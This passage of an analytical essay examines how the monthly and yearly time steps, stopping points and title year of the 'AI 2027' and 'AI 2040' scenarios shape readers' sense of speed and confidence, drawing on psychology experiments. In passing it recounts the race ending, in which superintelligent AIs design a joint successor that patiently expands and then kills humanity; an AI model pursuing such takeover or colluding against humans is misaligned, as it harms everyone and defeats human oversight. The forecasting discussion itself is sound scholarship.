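| Growth 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today's | 7–8 months | 3x |
| Insect-like economy, if it doubles every four weeks | 4 weeks | about 8,000x |
| Algae-like economy | 12 hours | runs out of ocean in two months |

If each part of the story covered one doubling, a robot economy that supplies itself would need yearly parts. The insect-like economy would need a return to monthly parts, and the algae would need two parts a day. The yearly step fits the authors' central guess about industry, but they admit that the guess is weak. They compare making it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars. In their scenario, superintelligences also convert existing factories about five times as fast as countries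 did in the Second World War, a figure the authors are "very uncertain" about.

Growth in the story may be faster than its stated doubling times imply. Between the end of 2028 and early 2030, an economy that doubles every year would a little more than double, and one that doubles every seven or eight months would grow three- or fourfold. But in that time the robot economy goes from producing a million robots a month to filling the old zones, the new zones and "large parts of the ocean". Either growth speeds up well beyond the stated figures, or the factories take up an enormous amount of space. If growth speeds up that much, a yearly part covers several doublings.

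Some sceptics think physical limits would slow AI progress from the start. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a world in which each small gain in intelligence lets AIs take over slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and the extra output makes the next small gain possible. Takeoff then lasts decades. An author who believed this could use yearly steps throughout, because research could never get far ahead of industry. The *AI 2027* team responds that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have. In their story, research can therefore advance quickly during 2027 while the factories change little.

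Physical technology also moves at more than one speed, and a yearly step suits the spread of machines much better than their improvement. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI gives a rough answer in February 2028, when it estimates that it could advance civilisation by decades in a year or two. At ten years of progress per year, engineers would see a year's worth of new designs about every five weeks, even if the number of factories only doubled annually.

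### Broad outcomes and particular moves

Vingean uncertainty implies that authors can't predict the moves of an agent much smarter than they are. They might therefore use long time steps to avoid describing those moves. They could then claim only that humans lose control and robots take over the economy, which might be true whatever the details.

The yearly parts include specific details that a story making only broad claims could have left out. By the end of 2029, the Dow Jones index has passed one million, and the two countries' AIs have designed a joint successor to replace them both. In 2030, that successor spends about three months expanding around the areas where humans live, then kills the humans. By 2035, rings of satellites made from trillions of tons of material from the planets orbit the sun.

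The yearly parts place events in "early 2028", "late 2029" or "mid-2030", so most dates are precise to a season or so instead of a month. The longer step allows specific claims about events without dating them to the month. When the AI Futures Project introduced its next scenario, it said both scenarios were meant to work things out step by step instead of relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia".

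The scenario sometimes justifies a plot development by showing that it requires only modest AI abilities. According to a box in the December 2027 section, the plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. If the AI were much better, the exact method described would be wrong, but the result could be the same.

That defence does little to support the timing. The AI in the story cares more about reliability than speed, because by waiting a few years it would lose only a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually reach in space. The date of the killing therefore depends partly on how long the AI chooses to wait. An equally capable but less patient AI might act in 2028, and a more patient one in 2040.

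The authors aren't very confident in the broad outcome either. In a note, they call it "quite plausible" that the AI would care to some extent about human well-being. If it did, humans might lose control but survive, and the first two yearly parts could be roughly right while the third was completely wrong.

### The slowdown ending

The slowdown ending is useful to compare with the race ending because the same team wrote both from the same branching point. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives only four months later, but the monthly parts continue for almost a year longer.

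| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Last monthly part | December 2027 | November 2028 |
| Monthly parts after the month it arrives | 0 | 7 |
| Yearly parts | 2028, 2029, 2030 | 2029, 2030 |
| 2028 US election | not mentioned | runs from March to November |
| Last date in the main text | 2035 | "around 2030" |

So the scenario does use monthly parts for a world with superintelligence. Industrial growth doesn't explain the move to yearly steps either, because the race ending covers in one yearly part much the same build-up that the slowdown ending spreads over ten monthly ones. In February 2028 OpenBrain begins converting car factories to make robots, and it plans to reach a million units a month by the middle of the year.

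The pace of AI research doesn't explain the longer time steps in the endings. In the slowdown ending, the AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 200 in February 2028. At that rate, an equal-progress rule that gave each part six months of ordinary progress would make each step less than a day long.

The endings differ most in how much people still decide. In the slowdown ending, humans keep control of the leading American AI and have an election coming. The committee that oversees OpenBrain agrees in March to give both parties equal access to the AI's advice. The vice president accepts his party's nomination in May, argues in September about who controls the AIs, and wins in November. The story then describes dramatic change in the world "over the next few years" and moves to yearly parts.

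This favours the explanation based on human choices, but it is only one comparison. An election also has a set calendar of primaries, conventions and debates, which would have made monthly parts easier to write whatever the authors thought about control.

They do seem to regard 2028 as the decisive year. At the end they ask whether the committee will eventually give up its power over the AIs or keep it indefinitely, and they explore both futures as plausible. But they think the core of that struggle would most likely have played out in 2028, and that by 2030 the members probably know whether their hold on power is secure. For the American public, something like a point of no return may therefore have passed at about the time the monthly parts end.

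*AI 2027* leaves open what a group of people will do, and it does so after eight monthly parts set in a world with superintelligent AIs. So unpredictable AIs weren't the only reason it became less specific. The slowdown ending has no part for the years after 2030, although a note says that life will probably change much more dramatically by 2035 or so.

### Yearly steps in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A* shows what time steps a scenario can use when governments hold AI back, here through an agreement that the United States and China reach in 2029. Astral Codex Ten describes the scenario as a year-by-year account through 2040.

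| Stretch of the story | AI progress | Time step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2029 agreement | Companies race | yearly |
| From 2029 to the mid-2030s | Slower, with all AI research public | yearly |
| Pause in the mid-2030s | Abilities held at a level above top human experts | yearly |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives | last year in the account |

The steps don't lengthen when progress slows. Under the equal-progress rule, the authors could have covered the whole pause in a single long part.

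The economy keeps changing during the pause, however. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo discusses the scenario's economy. By 2032–33, output is growing by about 85% a year, doubling every 13 or 14 months. The number of AIs doubles once or twice a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen replaces wages. The AI Futures Project has world output growing about 200-fold over the 2030s, or between seven and eight doublings.

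A yearly part of *AI 2040* therefore covers a little less than one doubling on average, close to the figure for the robot zones in *AI 2027*. The limit in *AI 2040* is political, because governments cap growth at one doubling a year. But the cap can't fully explain the yearly step, because the scenario also uses it before the agreement, when the economy is presumably growing much more slowly.

Kokotajlo's remarks to Rodriguez suggest another reason. He says that with AIs thinking at 100 times human speed, a naive calculation would give centuries of social progress in a year. He expects much less, because society still depends on humans who are "only thinking at 1x speed", though advice from AIs would speed them up. He thinks the result would feel like very rapid change to a human and like "hidebound tradition" to an AI.

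*AI 2040* also shows that yearly steps needn't mean that people have lost control, since they go on making important decisions throughout the 2030s, with more time for each. The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide with a Chinese rival only two months behind, while the agreement in *AI 2040* removes much of that pressure. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess, and perhaps restart some training runs, which he thinks would take more than a few months in total. Yearly steps are short enough to follow decisions that take years.

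The yearly steps depend on the agreement holding. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's warning that if it collapsed, companies might race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they would have had without it. Research would then go even faster than if nobody had ever slowed down. The plan tries to prevent this by having the newer data centres destroyed if the deal fails. An author who wrote that branch would have to return from yearly steps to monthly or even shorter ones.

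The yearly account in *AI 2040* ends when superintelligence arrives, whereas the race ending of *AI 2027* continues for about eight years after that point. *AI 2040* has an epilogue, though, which sketches possible solutions to the remaining problems instead of simply handing everything over to the AIs. The AI Futures Project publishes a longer-term plan for governing space separately from the story, under the heading "Speculative Analysis".

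## How the size of the time step affects a reader's sense of speed

Readers may draw conclusions from a scenario's monthly or yearly parts that its authors didn't intend. A reader of *AI 2027* forms an impression of how soon superintelligence will come, how quickly events will follow one another before then, and how sure the authors are. These impressions can vary independently. Someone could finish the story expecting superintelligence in 2040, yet agree that it would arrive nine months after the superhuman coder. Someone else could accept the date of December 2027 and still think the authors were guessing.

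Shorter steps could affect all of these impressions, and not necessarily in the same direction.

### Tests that use stories about AI

No published experiment seems to have varied the time step of an AI scenario, or to have asked people both before and after reading one when they expect superintelligence. A few experiments have tested something similar.

In March 2024, researchers randomly assigned people to read that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Those told it was imminent weren't significantly more alarmed than those told it was far off.

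If moving the date by 34 years makes so little difference, replacing yearly headings with monthly ones might make even less. But a reader can believe a change is close without worrying about it. The vignettes also gave a date without describing how the world would get there, so they don't test Scott Alexander's hope that a month-by-month account would make the outcome of *AI 2027* feel earned.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a design that would also work for testing a scenario. Participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles, and answered again. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views. They added a packet called "Doomsday", about severe, large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session could detectably shift those views. A test of monthly headings would need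 a similar check.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much a scenario can move people. In its two experiments, one on science funding (1,007 participants) and one on satellite cybersecurity (894), people wrote stories with an AI system about their own lives under different policies. They felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's vignette, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and closer than people who co-wrote something unrelated, by 0.80 and 0.90. The differences between these figures suggest that the expert's vignette alone increased this sense of closeness by about half a standard deviation compared with unrelated writing.

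That is a fairly large effect for a short text, but "closeness" here means how close a risk feels to oneself, not how soon it will happen. Since co-writing had an extra effect, readers who accept the *AI 2027* team's invitation to write their own scenarios might come away with a stronger sense that these events could happen to them, whatever time step they choose.

### How soon events seem to come

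People usually count the time to near events in days and to distant ones in years, so a small unit may itself suggest that an event is near. Lewis and Oyserman (2015), in *When Does the Future Begin?*, tested this on 82 adults online and 80 students. Participants read, for example, that John was shopping for a birthday present for a friend, and guessed when the party would be. Adults answering in days guessed about 5 days on average, while those answering in months guessed about 32 days. For a wedding that someone was saving for, people answering in months guessed 9 months on average, and people answering in years guessed 18 months.

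These differences are very large, averaging 3.5 standard deviations for the adults and 1.5 for the students. The answer format probably explains some of this. People answering in whole numbers of years above zero must say at least one year, which is already longer than the nine months people guessed when answering in months. Headings in a scenario don't restrict a reader's answer this way.

A dated scenario also tells the reader when things happen. When Lewis and Oyserman gave people the date, the unit no longer made an event feel nearer. They asked 400 adults to imagine a child starting college in 18 years or 6,570 days, or their own retirement in 30 or 40 years or the equivalent in days, and to rate how close it felt. Ratings for days and years differed by 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But the rating may have been too crude to detect much, because college in 18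 years didn't feel reliably closer than retirement in 40 years.

The unit did change people's plans. In three more experiments, with 386 adults in total, people who saw the time in days planned to start saving four times sooner than people who saw it in years, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. So monthly parts might make readers want to prepare sooner without making them expect superintelligence sooner. That would suit Kokotajlo, who hoped *AI 2027* would help people prepare. But the result may not apply to superintelligence, because most people already think they should save for retirement and know roughly how, while few readers know what they personally should do about superintelligence.

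Whether monthly headings make superintelligence seem nearer may therefore depend on whether the reader believes the dates. A reader who accepts "March 2027" doesn't need to infer a date from the size of the step, but one who rejects it has to guess, and might guess an earlier date after reading monthly headings than after reading yearly ones. Even then the comparison isn't exact, because a heading gives a date and the reader has to work out how far away it is. Someone who read "March 2027" in April 2025 could think of it as 23 months away or as about two years away.

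Shorter steps may also make events seem nearer because they leave more room for practical detail. *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments on a total of 490 students. In one, 56 students listed goals for the next few months, then thought about either how or why they would pursue each one. The "how" group expected to start in about 11 days and the "why" group in about 25. These figures are converted back into days from the published averages of logarithms. The other experiments used everyday activities such as opening a bank account, exercising or paying a bill. Calculated from the published results, the effect was about 1.3 standard deviations in the smallest experiment and about half a standard deviation in the others.

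A month-by-month account mostly describes how things happen, so it might make superintelligence seem nearer too. But the students were judging tasks that a person can start more or less at will, such as opening a bank account, and thinking about how to do one may remind people that they could do it this afternoon. If readers think about how to build superintelligence, they could just as well be reminded how much work is left.

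The theory behind these experiments has also done badly in replications. Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly, and Liberman and colleagues tested whether thinking abstractly also makes things seem more distant. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of the theory's founding experiments on time with 2,941 people, as part of a 78-lab project, and found an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood) reported another large experiment, which according to Calderon and colleagues found an effect in the predicted direction but much smaller than the original ones.

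Both replications tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, so concrete thinking could still affect when people expect an event to happen. But if the general link between distance and abstraction is this weak, there is little reason to expect the practical detail in a scenario to have a large effect.

### How sure the authors seem

There is better evidence that small units suggest precision. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", and asked them to circle the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar.

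| Stated duration | Average time between earliest and latest dates |
|---|---:|
| 1 year | 140 days |
| 12 months | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 84 days |

They found a smaller effect when they asked 267 people about a car repair. The range was about 25 days when the dealer estimated "1 month" and about 21 when the dealer estimated "30 days".

Their preferred explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to give as much information as they can support and no more. If someone chooses to count in weeks, listeners assume that the person knows the answer to within a few weeks. This should apply even more strongly to headings, because "March 2027" is a narrower claim than "2027", whereas "1 year" and "12 months" are the same length of time. A reader who infers more precision from the month is therefore reading the words correctly, but may be overestimating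 the authors' confidence, since they thought the story's 2027 could go five times faster or slower.

The effect is modest. If monthly headings narrowed a reader's range by as much as "12 months" did compared with "1 year", a four-year range would shrink to three years, which is still much wider than a month.

Greater confidence could also make events seem to come sooner. People know that projects usually run late, so when they widened the range they mostly added later dates. In another of Zhang and Schwarz's experiments, 128 people read a news article saying that a carmaker would release a new kind of car in either "2 years" or "104 weeks". The researchers asked how long the delay would be if the launch ran late. When the information came from the company's chief research officer, people expected a delay of almost 18 months after reading "2 years" and less than 10 months after reading "104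 weeks". Monthly headings might similarly make a reader allow less time for delays to superintelligence.

The unit had no reliable effect when people had reason to doubt the source. Among participants who read that the news about the car was a rumour from a fan website, the difference in expected delay was small enough to be chance. In an experiment with 65 people, participants thought a trustworthy power company was more likely to restore power close to the promised time if it had promised "96 hours" (49%) instead of "4 days" (26%). The effect disappeared for a company that had repeatedly falsified its financial records.

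So monthly headings could increase disagreement about a scenario. Readers who were impressed by Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast may take the months as a sign of how much he knows. Readers who think nobody can forecast superintelligence to the month may ignore them, or even count them against him. (People who had heard the rumour about the car thought an on-time launch slightly less likely with "104 weeks" than with "2 years", though the difference wasn't significant.)

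*AI 2027* also differs from these experiments in stating its uncertainty. A box gives the authors' range, so someone who reads it doesn't need to infer the range from the headings. But the box appears only once, whereas there are twelve monthly headings.

### How quickly events seem to follow one another

An eventful period tends to seem longer in memory. For *In search of lost time*, Faber and Gennari showed students animations of moving shapes lasting 3 to 9 seconds. Each animation had three versions of the same length: a basic one, one with an added change that repeated, and one with added changes that differed from one another. The students watched each animation three times, expecting a memory test on its content, but were then asked to rate how long it had lasted. In the results from 75 students, animations seemed longer when they contained more separate events and when those events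 were less alike. Jeunehomme and D'Argembeau similarly found that real-life events seemed longer when people recalled more moments from them.

If months in a story work the same way, an author who adds events to show how fast things are moving could make progress seem slower. If September 2027 were so eventful that a reader remembered it as two months, the same progress would seem to take twice as long.

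The kind of event matters too. Extra breakthroughs make a month seem longer in memory but also add progress, so the two effects may cancel, whereas extra meetings only make it seem longer. August, with its long discussions among officials, may therefore be the month of *AI 2027* most likely to seem slow.

But the students had watched the animations and could rely only on memory. Someone who reads about September 2027 hasn't lived through it, and knows that September has 30 days. A scenario could seem slow, as a long book does, without changing the reader's estimate of how long AI took to go from one milestone to the next.

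Extra words alone probably don't make a month seem longer to a reader. Jasinskaja (2025), in *Duration iconicity and pace in fictional narrative*, asked 50 people to estimate how long the events in single sentences took. Some read that a passenger put a bag on a seat, and others read the same sentence with a long description of the passenger added. The longer sentences raised the estimates by about 48% for events that last less than a minute, but made almost no difference for longer events, such as building a fence. The study was too small to show that short and long events really differ in this way. Almost everything in a dated scenario takes longer than a minute, so using more words for each month may make the story feel slower only if the extra words describe extra events.

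Headings could also change how readers connect one event to the next. Zwaan (2013) describes a 1996 study that used about two dozen short stories in which the next event came either "a moment later" or after a longer jump, such as "an hour later". After a longer jump, people read more slowly, had more trouble retrieving what came before, and connected the two events less strongly in long-term memory. *Temporal changes as event boundaries* reports four more experiments, which also found that readers treat a change of time as the end of one event and the start of another, and that they then retrieve earlier information more slowly and less accurately.

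A later study that Zwaan discusses replicated the slower reading but not the trouble with retrieval. It tested memory for objects, while the 1996 study tested memory for actions, which may explain the difference. If so, a reader who starts a new part of *AI 2027* will still remember OpenBrain and Agent-2, but may remember less clearly what people were doing with them.

Monthly headings could make a story seem slower. Twelve headings split 2027 into separate episodes, and a reader who doesn't connect them may not notice how quickly one led to another. A single heading for the year could make the story seem faster, because a reader could run together events that were months apart. This would follow from a proposal by Zwaan, which Jasinskaja describes, that readers assume each sentence describes something that happened right after the events of the previous one, unless they learn otherwise.

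But a monthly heading also reminds the reader how little time has passed. Twelve of them could give an attentive reader a vivid sense of speed, while a reader who skims them still encounters the boundaries but misses the reminder. The experiments with short stories can't settle which effect is stronger, because they used short time shifts, such as an hour or a day. In a scenario, every new part begins with a much larger shift, and readers may get used to these shifts.

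### How fast progress seems to accelerate

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that people understood acceleration less well when they saw more points along the curve. They gave 128 students in Leiden series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked what value each series would reach if it continued for as long again. Students saw three, five or seven numbers from a series, but the first and last were always the same.

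The table shows the answers their fitted equations give for one series. The correct answer is about 8,100.

| Numbers shown | Typical answer |
|---|---:|
| 3, 20, 148 | 780 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 440 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 320 |

Everyone's answers were far too low, and seeing more numbers made them worse. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. Students who saw only three numbers were more willing to give a large answer, but they were no more sensitive to the rate of growth.

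A monthly scenario also breaks a large change into smaller ones. In *AI 2027* the AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 3 in January to 50 in September, about a 17-fold increase. The scenario also gives values of 4, 10 and 25 in between, so the multiplier never grows by more than two and a half times from one figure to the next. If the Leiden result applies here, a reader who sees all five figures will expect less growth after September than one who sees only the first and last.

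A shorter time step can completely hide acceleration. In *AI 2027*, research is twice as fast in the January 2027 part as in the Early 2026 part, but the time step is a quarter as long, so the later part contains half as much algorithmic progress. A reader who judges speed by how much AI improves from one part to the next would think that progress had slowed by half.

Charts may not help much. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people grossly underestimate exponential growth in both graphs and series of numbers. People did considerably better when the same growth appeared as a series of falling numbers, but still only about a quarter of those who saw numbers got it right.

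An author could show acceleration by having each part cover the same amount of progress, so that the dates in the headings get closer together. *AI 2027* shortens its time step only once, so its headings don't show the acceleration that continues during 2027. An author who keeps monthly headings could still convey some of this acceleration by stating how long six months of ordinary progress now takes.

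These experiments provide only limited evidence about scenarios. The students had 20 seconds for each problem and saw the numbers without a story or any explanation of the growth. In a scenario, the author has already done the extrapolation, and readers only have to decide whether to believe it.

A reader who would never have predicted a multiplier of 50 may accept it after accepting 25 the month before. The Leiden result is consistent with this, because it concerns what people expect after the last number they see. Short steps could make each advance easier to believe and still leave readers underestimating what comes next.

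### How an experiment could separate these effects

A researcher could test much of this by rewriting the 2027 parts of *AI 2027*. Some people would read the original, with twelve headings, and others would read the same sentences under a single heading. Two more versions would leave out half the events, one with the monthly headings and one without. Every version would give the same dates for the main milestones, since otherwise some readers would have less information. Comparing the four would show whether the headings or the number of events affects how fast the story seems to move.

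The study would also need separate questions, because asking only whether AI is moving fast would mix several judgments together. Before and after reading, participants would say when they expect superintelligence and how long they think it would take to get there from a superhuman coder, regardless of when the coder arrives. After reading, they would also guess the range of dates that the authors considered likely.

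The number of readers a study needs depends heavily on which earlier result is the better guide. A researcher would need roughly 100 readers for each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on saving plans. Detecting an effect of 0.08 would take about 2,500 readers per version. That larger study would be expensive, because the main text of the race version of *AI 2027* has almost 10,000 words and would take about 38 minutes to read at the average silent reading speed for fiction that Jasinskaja cites. It would also be less urgent, because an effect that small would hardly change what any one reader believes.

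## How the stopping point affects a reader's sense of speed

A reader can judge how fast AI is advancing only from the period the author chose to describe. If progress keeps speeding up, an author who stops early leaves out the fastest part, so the same forecast can look slow or fast depending on its last date.

### One trajectory with three endings

Suppose everything in *AI 2027* happens as written, and an editor publishes three versions that end in late 2026, September 2027, and 2035, when the race ending actually stops. This thought experiment concerns a reader who extrapolates from the page, and it isn't evidence of what real readers would conclude.

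The late-2026 version could be a story about an important but fairly ordinary technology. In it, AI has sped up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The stock market has risen 30% in a year, and OpenBrain earns $35 billion annually. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs are doing very well. The public agrees that AI is the next big thing but argues about whether it is bigger than smartphones.

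A reader of this version might try to work out when AI will speed up research by a factor of 50. The factor rose from 1.5 to 2 in about ten months. If it keeps rising by the same amount every ten months, it will reach 50 in about eighty years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will double every two years and reach 50 in the spring of 2036. In the full story, it reaches 50 in less than nine months. The reader also can't tell how long takeoff lasts, because this version stops before either the superhuman coder or superintelligence arrives.

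Someone reading this version in the real 2026 would have other evidence. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* discusses surveys in which Anthropic employees estimated the speedup in coding at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. Coding is only part of research, and the forecasters think employees probably overestimate the effect. Still, a reader who knew these figures would be less likely to extrapolate in a straight line.

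In the September 2027 version, the factor goes from 2 to 50 in about eight and a half months, doubling every 1.8 months. The reader knows that six months have passed since the superhuman coder arrived, but not how much longer superintelligence will take. More than one guess is plausible, because OpenBrain is doing research faster than ever but is short of computing power for experiments and will soon reach the limits of its current kind of AI.

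Life outside the company has changed much less. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects most people to still be doing their jobs much the same way when AIs become superintelligent inside these companies. The September version shows extremely fast research in a fairly familiar world, so a reader who judges speed by the economy could finish it thinking that little had sped up.

The 2035 version puts takeoff at nine months, from the coder to superintelligence. But it also describes several years of factory building, and ends with the AIs' robots spread across the solar system. A reader who thinks of takeoff as the period when the world visibly changes might date it from 2028 to 2030 and conclude it lasted two or three years.

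| Last date | Highest research speedup stated | World at the end | Time from coder to superintelligence |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.5–2 | Some jobs lost | Not shown |
| September 2027 | 50 | Most people still working | More than six months |
| 2035 | 50 | Robots across the solar system | Nine months |

A later stopping point also gives readers more events to doubt. If *AI 2027* had stopped in September 2027, it would not have included the robot factories that Douthat (2025) questioned in his New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat doubted the timeline more than the eventual outcome, because robot factories need land and supply chains that people still control. He would bet on five to ten years between a superintelligence designing a robot plumber and large numbers of factories producing it. Kokotajlo thought that estimate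 was reasonable but expected the process to go substantially faster.

### The middle version in yearly and monthly steps

The editor could also publish the September version with different time steps. With monthly steps, readers would see the research speedup rise in stages from 3 times in January to 50 times in September. With yearly steps, they might read in the last part only that during 2027 AI took over coding and then the rest of AI research, and that research ended up 50 times as fast.

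A reader of the yearly version wouldn't know that the story stops in September. They would probably spread the increase over all of 2027, which gives a doubling time of 2.6 months instead of 1.8. They also couldn't tell whether the AI researcher came one month or ten months after the coder.

Changing the step without moving the stopping point makes the inferred doubling time about 1.4 times as long. Moving the stopping point back from September 2027 to late 2026, while keeping the monthly step, makes the doubling time about 13 times as long (24 months instead of 1.8).

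The stopping point matters so much because the growth rate rises sharply in 2027. If the research speedup had doubled every six months throughout, a reader could have found that rate from any part of the story, and an early stop would have left out only how far the growth went. The comparison covers only what a careful reader could calculate, so it might miss effects that monthly headings have on a reader's impressions.

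### Stops that look like endings

*What 2026 looks like* resembles the late-2026 version. At its last date, AI has had no visible effect on world economic growth, but Kokotajlo expected much faster change soon afterwards. According to the history of his forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from early 2026, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 2029 when he wrote the story in 2021. Nine months before writing it, he gave roughly a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030.

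A reader who extrapolated from the story's economy would have expected something very different. Kokotajlo warned readers that the story was unfinished, so they could treat the later years as missing. Without the warning, they could easily have assumed that things settle down in 2026.

In "Plateau", one of CFG's possible futures, a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls. By 2027 the most interesting work is on smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The scenario continues to 2029, so readers can see that no intelligence explosion follows. *AI 2027* describes a much more eventful 2026, but if it stopped there without explanation, readers would have to guess whether the boom was about to level off, as in "Plateau", or lead to an intelligence explosion.

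A short explanation of the expected pace would help readers a lot. Just before the scenario reaches January 2027, the authors say that AI's effects on the world are about to start compounding. If an editor cut everything after that passage, readers wouldn't know how fast 2027 would go, but they would know that the authors expected it to be faster than 2026.

### The year in the title

*AI 2027* is named after the year when superintelligence arrives in its story. The AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and the story's last date is 2035. The lead author, Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028 two months before publication.

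The team disclosed this. Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On the scenario's site, though, the explanation was in a footnote. The introduction to a PDF edition available in July 2025 describes much of the work as guesswork and calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but it doesn't explain why 2027 is in the title.

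Many people heard about the scenario secondhand, usually in a much shorter form. The New York Times ran the Kokotajlo interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Douthat opened by saying that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027, and a few minutes later Kokotajlo said he now thought it would be "more like 2028". Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours introduced the scenario more precisely, as describing how the world might get to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. Axios later called it a report "predicting dire outcomes", which leaves out the dates and the more hopeful of the two endings.

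On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference. Lifland has accepted that the team perhaps should have signalled it more strongly, but thought this could have been hard to do without losing credibility with readers unused to so many caveats.

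### Reports of a delay

A few weeks after the note, the team published a new statistical model with later dates, and several newspapers reported it as a change of mind. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine Inc began its headline with "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

Inc's headline doesn't match the scenario, in which humanity is destroyed in 2030 in one ending and survives in the other. The AI Futures Project objected that some articles implied the team had been confident about 2027. It said the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the team's old modal year with results from the new model, which used median settings. It said the four papers also treated those results as Kokotajlo's view, although the model was using Lifland's settings.

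The published forecasts show how much these mistakes could matter. The table gives each forecaster's median for AGI.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Starting from Kokotajlo's modal year, 2027, instead of his median makes his change look a year longer. Someone who made that mistake and also mixed up the two forecasters, comparing Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's new median, would get a delay of seven and a half years.

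The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, and a shift of two and a half years in nine months is large. But it wasn't a retraction of a confident prediction. It also wasn't sudden, because more than half of the change had been public since August 2025, when Kokotajlo gave a median of about the end of 2029. The team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the comparison "tricky" for reporters.

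The delay also didn't last. Three months after releasing the new model, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again, and it continued to do so for the rest of 2026. A reader who treated the January reports as final would have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

### Stories without surprises

Leaving out surprises can make a scenario faster than the future its author expects, even if the author isn't trying to tell a fast story. A sympathetic reader of *AI 2027* made this argument soon after it was published. The authors kept asking what would most plausibly happen next, and because any particular war, scandal or sudden tariff on chips is unlikely, they included few such events. But some disruption will probably happen. The reader predicted that people would later judge the scenario too fast.

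Suppose there is a 20% chance that nothing major goes wrong, and eight possible obstacles each have a 10% chance of being the one that occurs. An author who chooses the most likely single story will include no obstacle, even though there is an 80% chance that one occurs. If each obstacle would cause a one-year delay, that story has an 80% chance of being a year too fast.

Surprises such as a hardware breakthrough can also speed up progress, but there is much more room for delay. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he gave a 10–20% chance to AGI taking much longer than about ten years, perhaps because of another long slump in AI research. A story in which AGI arrives in 2027 can't include that possibility.

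An author can't solve this by adding one of the eight obstacles. That would make the speed more realistic, but the chosen obstacle would have only a 10% chance of being the right one, and readers might take it as a forecast. It would be easier to move all the dates later without giving a reason. When Kokotajlo's median changed, the *AI 2027* team considered setting the story about a year later, but decided that this would take a lot of extra time and wouldn't really change the story's implications.

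That is a fair defence if the scenario is mainly about what follows from automating AI research. It is a weaker defence of the dates, since a year's difference would matter to a reader deciding how soon to prepare.

Lifland replies that the team chose a plausible story and didn't claim it was the average one. He told AXRP in August 2026 that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for takeoff, or close to it. Elsewhere he has said that using a modal year is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. By that standard, the choice of 2027 was acceptable, and the main problem was that few people noticed the explanation.

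The argument about surprises also matters less within a very short takeoff. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave those already in data centres running, so it might take many months to slow research much. A blockade that began halfway through the takeoff in *AI 2027* might come too late to change it, whereas one in 2025 could have delayed everything that followed.

Events have partly supported the prediction that the story would seem too fast. Real progress was slower than the story at first, but by November 2026 the authors thought AI's effect on research was ahead of the story. A story without surprises is likely to move faster than real events on average, but it can still turn out too slow.

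### What an author can do

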